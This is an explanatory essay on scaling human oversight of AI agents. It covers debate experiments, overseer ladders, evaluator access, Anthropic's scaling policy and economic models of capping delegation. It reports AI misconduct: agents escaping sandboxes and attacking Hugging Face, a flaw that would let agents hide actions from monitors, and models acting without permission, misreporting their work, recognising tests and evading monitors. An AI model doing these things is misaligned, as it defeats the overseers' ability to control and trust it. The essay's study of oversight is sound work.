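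The hope is that people can recognise a flaw more easily than they can find one. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a 300-page contract lets the supplier raise prices. One AI system tells her it doesn't, and another quotes a clause on page 212 as evidence that it does. She has to understand only that page and an argument about it, which she may manage even though she could not have reviewed the whole contract.

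Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. According to a summary in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), both human and AI judges were less accurate in consultancy than in debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many of the human judges' errors occurred because consultants obscured the relevant evidence. Ordinary chatbot use is a kind of consultancy, since one model gives an answer and one person decides whether to accept it.

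*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for judges' prior beliefs to isolate the effect of debate. Debate helped human judges, especially those who had been less confident, but did not reliably help weaker AI models. In one setting, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. If debate had no effect, changes at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 7% for Claude, so neither result is very firm. Still, the results give little support to replacing human judges with weaker AI models.

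*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative format, in which two systems work through their disagreement step by step and present what they agree on. This format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges and did 2.8% to 3.7% worse with stronger ones. The researchers think weak judges find it easier to follow a consensus than to judge a clever argument. This is plausible, but the two systems may agree on a wrong answer. In a debate, one of them has to attack the answer even if both would have accepted it.

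Developers can also use debate during training, when a judge's verdicts decide which answers a model learns to give. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested this by having a critic argue about a stronger model's answer before a weaker judge rated it. A judge's mistakes do more harm in training than in a single decision, because the model learns from them.

### A ladder of overseers

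Nested oversight extends the idea to systems far more capable than any person. People first check a system slightly stronger than the ones they already trust. Once they trust that system, they use it to help check a stronger one, and so on.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, built a model of how well this could work. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. Under the standard formula, the weaker side's chance of winning is

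1 / (1 + 10^(gap / 400))

where the gap is the stronger side's rating minus the weaker side's. Equal players each win half the time. With a gap of 200 points the weaker side wins about 24% of the time, with 400 about 9%, and with 800 about 1%.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to see through or contain another model. In Mafia, five villagers look for one hidden enemy. In debate, a judge has to pick the true side. In a coding game, an auditor searches a program for a fault that another model has hidden. In a war game, a monitor tries to keep a simulated AI from escaping a fictional company. The researchers gave each model one rating for general ability, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings for each role in each game. They worked out how skill at each game rises with general ability.

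When the overseen system was 400 points stronger in general ability, the overseers' estimated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the coding game and 9.4% in the war game. These figures already assume the best number of steps in the ladder. The debate rate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing at random. The rates near 9% match the chess rating formula mostly by coincidence, because a 400-point gap in general ability need not mean a 400-point gap in skill at a particular game.

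How the overseer's success rate changes as AI becomes more capable may matter more than how high it is. In debate, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters were no harder to judge, so more capable AI would on balance help the overseer. In the coding game, extra ability helped the side hiding the fault much more than it helped the auditor. However, the stronger models gained mostly because more of their tampered programs still worked, not because the tampering was harder to spot.

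A ladder of overseers only helps if the task favours the overseer. Suppose the system to be checked is 800 Elo points stronger than the best trusted overseer, and skill at the task rises point for point with general ability. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage against an equal, a single check faces a gap of 400 points and succeeds about 9% of the time. With one system in between, each of the two checks has a 50% chance of success, so both succeed 25% of the time. Four steps raise the chance to 33%, but eight lower it to 27%, because every step has to succeed. If the task favours neither side, one check succeeds about 1% of the time, and adding a second step lowers the chance slightly.

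These were simple games, and the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be. They tested only single steps and calculated the rest. They noted that real debaters might collude to fool the judge, and that some false claims may simply be easier to argue for. So the percentages are not forecasts for any real system. The decline in success as the gap widens seems more reliable, and it means checkers have to improve along with the systems they check.

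### Shared blind spots

The ladder calculation treats the steps as independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Engels and colleagues accept that this may be false in practice, and that errors could compound or cancel out.

Suppose an AI reviewer misses 100 of every 1,000 errors. A second reviewer that is equally good and fully independent would catch 90 of those 100, leaving 10. But suppose no model built in the same way can recognise 80 of the 100, and the first reviewer missed the other 20 by chance. A second reviewer of the same kind would then catch almost all of the 20 and none of the 80. More reviewers of this kind would add almost nothing, although ten approvals would look very convincing.

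In *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), Shi and DiFranzo argue that a checker can share an agent's blind spots when it uses the same model, background information and goal. They did not measure how often this happens. They add that a different model doesn't solve the problem if it relies on the same incomplete record, and neither does a human reviewer who sees only the agent's summary. The checker needs different evidence. If an agent books flights, for example, the checker should look up the fare and the passenger's name in the airline's system instead of reading the agent's account.

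### Checking rules and records

A minister with 200 decisions a week doesn't have to read them all. She can write rules for her officials, limit what they may sign, and require records that someone can inspect later. People who oversee AI agents can do the same, so that they rely less on checking individual acts.

Shi and DiFranzo examined how much of this machinery is visible to the public. They collected 63 documents about AI agents (46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks) and recorded which controls each described. Four of these controls correspond closely to the four things that have to grow.

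| What has to grow | What Shi and DiFranzo looked for | Clearly described | Partly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Records of what the agent did | 37 | 23 |
| Judgement | A checker independent of the agent | 4 | 36 |
| Power to stop | A checkpoint before an important act | 6 | 40 |
| Power to reverse | A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 |

Only one document clearly described how a person affected by an agent's action could challenge it, and it concerned AI design in general, not a working agent. The subpostmasters faced a similar problem when they couldn't get the error records they needed for their defence. Someone whose booking an agent cancels may not even know an agent did it.

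The audit's counts suggest that people who build agents have described records much more fully than ways of acting on them. The counts don't show how many agents lack these controls, because one person did the coding, the sample favoured detailed documents, and companies may have controls that they don't publish. Research papers about what agents can do are also unlikely to discuss refunds.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend checkpoints just before acts that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a message to a customer, rather than more approvals, which people soon click through without reading. They also distinguish repair from retrying. An agent that fails to send an email can try again, but one that has sent the wrong email can't take it back, and retrying may make matters worse.

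In October 2026, Mohammad Mehdi Gholinejad proposed a similar change for software in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*. Reviewers usually read changes to the code. He wants people to instead check a written record of the developers' decisions and of the contracts that define what each part of the program must do for the others. Software would then check every change against that record. He argues that people can still judge the decisions because these are short, stable and far fewer than the changes.

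He illustrated the reason with a model. Suppose each change relies on five recorded facts, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes then rest on at least one outdated fact, though not all of them will be wrong. Reviewers can read 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the ones with outdated facts. Four or five get through when there are 100 changes a day, and about 208 when there are 1,000. If an automatic check covered all 1,000 changes and caught 90%, about 23 would get through. If people also updated the records often enough that only 1% of the facts were out of date, the number would fall to about five, roughly the same as at 100 changes a day.

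Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from his method. He examined 452 of the most popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that nearly half had a file of instructions for AI agents. In the typical file that mentioned locations in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how he counted. This shows that written records often don't match the software, but not that the mismatch misleads agents. His own tool also has a weak point, because the agent itself carries out the review step. He leaves open whether this will remain reliable as agents improve.

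*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a more ambitious legal proposal. Current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a person or company, software that tests the agent's acts against contracts and laws written in a form computers can apply, and a way to withdraw the agent's legal authority. The proposal still needs testing, and someone would have to get governments to set up the register and companies to use it. The agents that cause the most trouble may also be the unregistered ones.

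All these proposals depend on good rules, which work best in cases that people foresaw when writing them. Few people would have thought to forbid test agents from setting up a message board, as hundreds of OpenAI's did in July 2026. A list of the only actions an agent may take would handle surprises better, but it comes close to a cap on delegation.

### Outsiders inside the company

A company that writes its own rules and checks its own records is still judging itself. In Bovens's terms, it needs an outside forum that can question it and judge its answers.

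A safety case can give outsiders something definite to judge. It is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made operators of offshore oil platforms write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a reviewer can look for the weakest step in the argument without repeating all the work, though the reviewer still has to understand it. Other industries can also aim at agreed numbers. Engels and colleagues mention American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Their own percentages for oversight games are an early attempt at such numbers for AI, but are far from anything a regulator could use.

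Until recently, outside testers often saw only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this isn't enough. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and testing the model can't reveal those. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it's being tested. Apollo Research's business is evaluating AI systems, so it benefits if companies accept this argument, but the Hugging Face case supports it.

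In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR, the organisation that had investigated the incident, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of its systems and the company's own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six people from METR received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and details of how the models are built. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can require it to remove information in a few categories fixed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

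These terms are better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in the summer, when OpenAI chose the period METR could examine and excluded its own response from the investigation. But they apply only to METR. Anthropic has three levels of evaluator, and those at the lowest level need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison hurt Anthropic's case, since large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's article *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He said that evaluators with employee-level access will have as much to read as employees do and will spend most of their time keeping up, which is another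 reach gap. He suggested judging the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable, which would apply proportional oversight to the auditors. Security firms sell testing, so he too has an interest, but his point about the team's size is hard to dispute.

OpenAI followed on 16 November by making agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, and that these agreements didn't do so. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz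 thought this was plausibly true, which shows how much less the accord requires than Altman had promised.

A company can reinterpret or drop a voluntary promise whenever it becomes expensive. An audit law, such as the one Illinois has passed, is harder to drop. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators legal powers, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that it suits agents badly. The Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, and regulators monitor only intermittently. Governments also struggle to pay for the technical expertise they need. A regulator could therefore have the legal power to stop an agent but not learn about the problem until months later.

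Courts act later still, but they can impose consequences that an evaluator can't. On the same day that OpenAI signed its agreements, California sued it over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged attacks. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state claims that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Evaluators' reports could matter because judges will need someone to explain what adequate safeguards would have been.

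### Giving the checkers time

These checks take time to build, and the systems keep changing. Dario Amodei, one of the three researchers who proposed debate, now runs Anthropic. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that investing in safety was no longer enough and that companies should slow the improvement of their models "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

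He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He had seen from the Hugging Face incident what a badly behaved group of agents could do. The incident caused little damage, but he worried that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He offered no calculation for this estimate.

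Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study in the extra time. Now there is plenty, and he believes that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that he would use them for work such as alignment, testing, better day-to-day operations, and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model.

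A formula from Engels and colleagues helps show what slowing down can achieve. Suppose each new generation of AI carries a 5% chance that people permanently lose control of it. After 14 generations, they will more likely than not have lost control. That takes three and a half years at four generations a year, and 14 years at one a year. If the chance stays at 5%, slowing down only postpones the loss. But if developers use the time to cut the chance to 1%, it takes about 69 generations for the loss to become more likely than not. The figures are invented, but they support Amodei's insistence on using the time well.

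His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would accept evaluators with employee-like access, as Anthropic did the following month. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Evaluators come first because without them nobody could check that companies were keeping to the agreed pace.

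In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He didn't think such a company should police its industry. Even if its concern is sincere, a leading company stands to gain from a slowdown that keeps competitors in their current order. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlined possible legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. That partly answers Karpf, since a law would bind Anthropic too, though Anthropic would have helped to shape it.

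### A pledge that gave way

Anthropic had already tried a version of proportional oversight on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic described the approach as "proportional, iterative, and exportable". According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required Anthropic to pause training stronger models if its safety work fell behind.

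Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called it the most significant update so far. In a statement reported by Firstpost, Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, the policy's argument is that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. Anthropic's new commitments include regular risk reports, a safety roadmap and external review.

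The company's argument could be right. If the most careful developer stops, its customers may move to less careful ones, and it can no longer study the most capable models or influence how others build them. But this argument works only if the company that pauses is more careful than the rest, and every company can believe that about itself. If they all reason this way, none of them ever pauses. The pledge was supposed to hold even when keeping it hurt the company's business, and competition is the main reason keeping it would.

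In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credited Anthropic's old policy with somewhat stronger safeguards and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks, an idea that lawmakers in California and New York then put into law. But he complained that Anthropic had changed some requirements when they became inconvenient, and had now largely replaced firm commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. He also noted that the policy had never produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. A rule that ties safeguards to capability is hard to apply if people can't agree on how capable a model is.

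Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to its changelog. A company should update its rules as it learns, but when it writes the rules it has to obey, outsiders can't easily tell whether frequent revisions reflect learning or backsliding.

This suggests that proportional oversight works poorly as a private promise. A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so, while its rivals' systems keep growing and other people remain exposed to them. The rule would be much more stable if it bound all the leading developers at once. Amodei asked for something like this in essays seven months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, which is at least consistent with the reasons the company gave.

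### Who oversees the overseers

If companies need evaluators, the evaluators need checking too. Overseers can check one another, so this doesn't require an endless chain of them. Anthropic can remove sensitive information from METR's reports, and METR can tell the public that a removal was unjustified. Journalists and legislators can question both of them, and voters can dismiss the legislators. No overseer has to be wiser than the others, but they need different interests, so that one gains by exposing another's mistake.

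Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess, but evaluators who depend on a company for access also have a reason not to offend it. METR admitted that a similar worry had affected some of its drafting decisions about OpenAI. The pool of qualified evaluators is small, and METR now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could leave the same problem undetected at both companies, just as models can share a blind spot. AI could add to this risk, since evaluators with too much to read will probably rely on AI agents, as METR did in the summer. If those agents come from the company under assessment, they may miss the same things its own monitors missed.

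A regulator could test the evaluators by having a company hide a known fault in its records and seeing whether they find it, much as reviewers can plant errors to measure how many they catch. Failing such a test would be embarrassing, but it would reveal more about the evaluators than a long series of reports that found no faults.

Bank supervision also offers a way to pay for independent examiners. The main federal supervisor of American national banks gets most of its budget from fees that the banks can't refuse to pay, so it doesn't depend on their goodwill from year to year. But a bank can move to a different supervisor by changing its type of licence, and critics have long worried that supervisors go easy on banks to keep them. An AI company that chooses its own evaluators has far more freedom than a bank has in choosing its supervisor.

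## Capping what may be delegated

Good evaluators take years to train. In the meantime, a company or a government can cap what AI systems may do, however capable they are. If a firm caps its purchasing agent at £1,000 per payment, that limit still applies after ten thousand payments without a mistake. Under proportional oversight, that record and a better way of checking payments would be reasons to raise the limit.

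### Kinds of limit

Some caps put a whole subject off limits. A hospital might let an agent book appointments and order supplies but never change a prescription. Constitutions do the same when they reserve powers. The Scotland Act 1998 lets the Scottish Parliament run schools and hospitals but reserves defence and foreign policy for Westminster, and the Scottish Parliament couldn't gain control of defence by showing that it would manage it well. Such limits are clear in central cases but vague at the edges. An agent that can't change prescriptions can still leave a patient without medication by booking the next appointment for after the tablets run out.

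A cap can also limit volume or speed, such as payments per day or the number of copies an agent may start. The nearest constitutional parallel is control of money. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 forbade the Crown to raise money without Parliament's consent, which limited how much a king could do without listing which acts were allowed. If a firm's reviewers can check 400 items a day, the firm can cap its agents' output at that number. This immediately closes the gap between what the agents produce and what the reviewers can check, but it gives up most of what the agents could have produced.

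Limits on irreversible acts give people time to correct a mistake before the damage is permanent. For instance, an agent may prepare to delete a database, but the deletion goes ahead only after a person confirms it or a week passes. A Roman law of the late fourth century required officials to wait thirty days before carrying out an unusually harsh sentence from the emperor. Church historians claimed that Theodosius I made the law after ordering a massacre at Thessalonica in anger.

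Terms of office limit the length of a mandate. Roman dictators, whom the republic appointed in emergencies, traditionally served for six months at most, and nobody can win more than two American presidential elections. A firm can limit an AI agent's mandate in the same way by making its access expire every Friday unless someone renews it. If everyone forgets about the agent, it loses its power. The benefit disappears if people renew access as automatically as they approve the agent's requests.

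The crudest cap limits how capable an agent may be. Athenian citizens could vote to exile a man for ten years without charging him with anything, and Aristotle explained this as a way of removing people whose wealth, friends or influence made them too powerful. Rulers who hired mediocre viziers privately applied a similar limit. Such a cap works without any judgement of the agent's conduct, but it also loses whatever good the able person would have done.

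### Why a limit is easier to check

An auditor can check that a £900 payment is under a £1,000 cap by comparing two numbers, but to judge whether the payment was wise she has to know what the firm bought, whether it needed it and what other suppliers charge. A court can likewise tell that a president's term has ended without deciding whether he governed well. A cap can therefore work even where an overseer makes too many errors for her case-by-case review to be worthwhile. Software can often enforce the cap before the act, rather than detect a breach afterwards.

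Limits have this advantage only if someone outside can observe whether they are being kept. Enforcing "The agent must not manipulate customers" takes the judgement that caps are supposed to make unnecessary, even though the rule is worded like a cap.

A different problem with countable limits is that activity moves to whatever they leave out. An agent limited to £1,000 per payment can split a £5,000 purchase into five payments. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers, partly because satellites could count them. Both kept to the limit but put more warheads on each missile, so the danger it was meant to contain kept growing.

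A limit also has to withstand attempts to get around it, and a rule is easy to check only if the agent can't disable the check. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were already under a cap, since they were supposed to be isolated.

### Where to set the limit

Economists have had a precise version of this problem since Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018) traces the research from Holmström through Melumad and Shibano in 1991 to Alonso and Matouschek in 2008. In these models, the principal decides which actions to allow, and an agent who knows more than she does picks one of them. The principal doesn't reward the agent for results.

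A hypothetical charity has set aside £100,000 for the next flood and lets an agent decide how much of it to spend. The right share to spend, x, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can see x and the charity can't, but the agent prefers to spend x + b, where b is its bias. The loss is the square of the error, so overspending by 20 percentage points is four times as bad as overspending by 10.

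If the charity decides alone, the best it can do is always spend half, and its average loss is 1/12, or 0.083. An agent with complete freedom overspends by b every time, so the loss is b². With a cap of c, the agent spends x + b when that is below c, and otherwise spends c. For a cap at least as large as b, the average loss is then

b² × (c − b) + ((1 − c)³ + b³) / 3

The first part comes from floods small enough for the agent to spend what it likes, and the second from floods where it hits the cap. Raising the cap slightly adds to the loss at a rate of b² and reduces it at a rate of (1 − c)². The loss is smallest where these are equal, which is at

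c = 1 − b

For example, if b is 0.1, the best cap is 0.9. The agent hits this cap whenever the right share is above 0.8, and the right share in those floods averages 0.9. The best cap is therefore the share the charity would choose if it knew only that the agent had hit the cap.

| Bias b | Loss if the charity decides alone | Loss without a cap | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
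| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a small bias, the cap reduces the loss by only 13%. With a bias of 0.4, free delegation causes almost twice the loss of no delegation, while capped delegation does slightly better than no delegation. With a bias of 0.5 or more, the agent always wants to spend at least half, so it always hits the cap and the charity gains nothing by delegating.

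The charity could use a more complicated rule than a cap, such as allowing small and large grants but no medium ones. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates Alonso and Matouschek's test for when such rules can't help. The test multiplies the chance that the right action is x or lower by the gap between what the agent wants at x and what the principal wants on average at x and below. If the product, plotted against x, always curves upward, the best rule allows at most one unbroken range of actions. For the charity the product is x²/2 + bx, which curves upward. The range needs only an upper limit because this agent only ever overspends.

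Real biases need not be constant, and the charity may not know how likely floods of different sizes are. *Random Cap* (2026) looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result and finds that the principal should draw the cap at random, presumably because the worst situation for one cap isn't the worst for another. It notes that this result depends on squared losses and a constant bias, and calls it "a structural benchmark rather than a universal claim". *Delegation without Priors* (2026) lets the bias change with the state and finds that a random cap is still best in some cases. A regulator would have trouble defending a limit picked by lottery. A bigger problem is that *Delegation without Priors* assumes the principal knows how biased her agent is in every state.

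### When nobody knows the bias

The charity would normally learn b from an audit. If nobody can audit the agent, the charity won't have the value of b it needs to calculate the best cap.

Being unsure of the agent's bias adds fairly little to the charity's loss. Suppose the charity thinks a bias of 0.1 and one of 0.4 are equally likely. The best cap is then one minus the square root of the average squared bias, or about 0.71. Using the average bias of 0.25 would give a cap of 0.75, so uncertainty about the bias is a reason for a tighter limit. The average loss is about 0.047, compared with 0.042 if the charity could find out which agent it had.

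If the charity knows that the agent tends to overspend but not by how much, any cap above 0.5 is risky. An agent with a large enough bias would always spend up to the cap, and the charity would do worse than if it had decided alone. A cap of exactly 0.5 can't do worse than deciding alone. The agent can then depart from the charity's choice only by spending less, and an agent that leans towards spending will do so only when the flood is small. The average loss is 0.042 if the agent has no bias and never rises above the 0.083 of deciding alone. So it is safe to let an agent depart from the standard choice in the direction it doesn't favour.

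Suppose, finally, that the charity doesn't know which way the agent leans. Any freedom might then be misused, and the only rule that guarantees a result no worse than deciding alone is to delegate nothing. This is uncomfortable for AI developers, because a developer who can't tell what a system ended up aiming at may not know the direction of its bias either. But people hire managers without such a guarantee, and a developer with some evidence that a large bias is unlikely can reasonably accept some risk.

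*Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) offers a way around part of the problem when there are several decisions. Suppose floods hit two towns, each with its own fund, and the agent wants to overspend by the same amount in both. The charity can fix the total at £100,000 and let the agent divide it. The agent can't overspend on both towns and has no reason to prefer one, so it divides the money according to need. The combined loss falls from 0.167 to 0.083 however large the bias is, even when delegating either decision separately would be pointless. But if the agent secretly favours one town, the division will be biased.

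### Ceilings set by evidence

Banks already must not delegate decisions they can't later defend. A bank that refuses a loan must explain why, and supervisors expect it to be able to show how it made the decision. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) describes an experiment with real credit data in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to cross the approval threshold. An auditor who had only the updated model couldn't reproduce the refusal. A bank may not control such updates, because an outside supplier often controls the model and decides when to replace it.

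Han defines the verifiability gap as the verification that a decision's authority requires minus the verification that the surviving evidence allows, or zero if the evidence is sufficient. The required verification rises as an agent moves from assisting, to recommending, to acting with approval, to acting alone. The result is an "authority ceiling", a limit on the authority that a bank can defensibly give an agent, however capable it becomes. The available evidence sets this limit, which is lower for decisions with higher stakes.

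Han proposes this ceiling, but the experiments don't test it. They show several ways in which evidence gets lost, but not whether banks delegate less as a result. A bank that expects few audits might delegate beyond the ceiling, since other people bear some of the harm. Han argues that firms should limit actions instead of reviewing explanations when they can't rely on the explanations. A bank can observe that unreliability, and could respond by requiring human approval before an agent closes a money-laundering alert. Han also proposes that running a system without serious human review weakens people's ability to review it, so the ceiling could fall over time.

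### Bans on full autonomy and irrevocable power

Some researchers want a limit on delegation that would stay in place regardless of evidence. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face divided agents into levels by how much control people give up. They argued that the risks to people grow with each level and that nobody should build agents at the highest, which are roughly those that write and run their own code outside any constraints people have set. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) instead defines full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight.

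The definition matters for enforcement because an inspector can find out whether an agent may run new code without restriction, but would struggle to establish whether its objectives are its own. A ban defined by an agent's constraints is also more modest than it sounds, because it requires every agent to have some limit but doesn't specify how tight. A company could comply with a cap so high that the agent never reached it.

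Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, distinguishes between power that people can take back and power that they can't. The company expects to let its models do more on their own as trust in them grows. It considers giving AI systems high-stakes power that could become irrevocable a much larger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it wants to avoid for now where possible. In effect, the constitution proposes proportional oversight for revocable power and a somewhat flexible cap on irrevocable power. But power can become irrevocable without anyone deciding to grant it. For example, a firm whose staff have forgotten how to do the work has the legal right to switch off its AI agents but can't do so in practice.

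In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the best-known statement in favour of a cap on capability. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental work, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and controllably. Nobody can reliably predict whether a training run will produce such a system, so a government would have to limit something it could measure instead, such as the computing power used. Developers would then have a reason to get more ability out of the same computing power, much as missile builders did with their warheads.

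### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI imposed several limits on itself in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models.

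During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and it says that agents could not have trivially used any of these routes while hiding from its monitors. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything affecting the safeguards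 on its products, but they hadn't verified this.

An 11-day pause that a company starts and ends by its own judgement is a weak cap. The ban on internet access that replaced it is probably more useful because it has no end date and an outsider could test it.

In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) reported that it hadn't met the company's safety standards. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might be unsafe. If a model doesn't reliably respect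 the limits in its instructions, caps on what it may do work only if other software enforces them.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, about seven weeks later and days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's safety document, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the complaints about the shelved model. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

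OpenAI deserves some credit for giving up a release and for publishing these results. But it wrote the standard, judged both models against it and decided when to proceed, and its own results don't clearly show that the faults that caused the delay were gone. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading as models improve.

### What caps give up

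Jain also described the difficulty of keeping a model within its limits without making it lazy, meaning prone to give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness while getting worse at staying within its authority. Comparing one pair of models can't establish that the first change caused the second, but the conflict is easy to understand, since asking for permission and stopping at a barrier both leave work undone.

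The delegation model has the same conflict, as *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* points out. With a bias of 0.4, the charity caps spending at 0.6. In the 40% of floods that call for more than this, the charity and the agent would both prefer to spend more. The charity can't allow exceptions for severe floods, because it relies on the agent to report how severe each flood is, and an agent that wants to spend more would report severe floods too often. The cap therefore works only if the charity keeps to it even when a flood calls for more.

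People rarely see the harm that caps cause. A hospital will hear about an agent that prescribes the wrong drug, but perhaps not about a wrong prescription that an agent spotted and had no authority to change. Capped agents therefore need a way to pass cases to people who can act on them, and there must be enough of those people to handle the cases. If there aren't, the queue becomes another reach gap.

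### Rivals and drifting limits

A company that caps itself while its rivals don't may lose customers to them, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its unconditional pledge to pause. A firm that limits its own payment agent gives up some convenience, but a developer that stops training may fall behind for good. Caps are easier for rivals to agree on than proportional oversight, because companies can count what a cap limits but can't easily verify whether another company's oversight is good enough.

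Limits also tend to rise once they become inconvenient. The six-month limit on Roman dictators held for centuries, until Sulla took the office without a time limit in 82 BC. Caesar later received it for ten years and then for life. By custom, American presidents served no more than two terms until Franklin Roosevelt won a third in 1940, during a world war. The limit became law in 1951. In both cases an emergency, or a claim of one, made the exception look reasonable.

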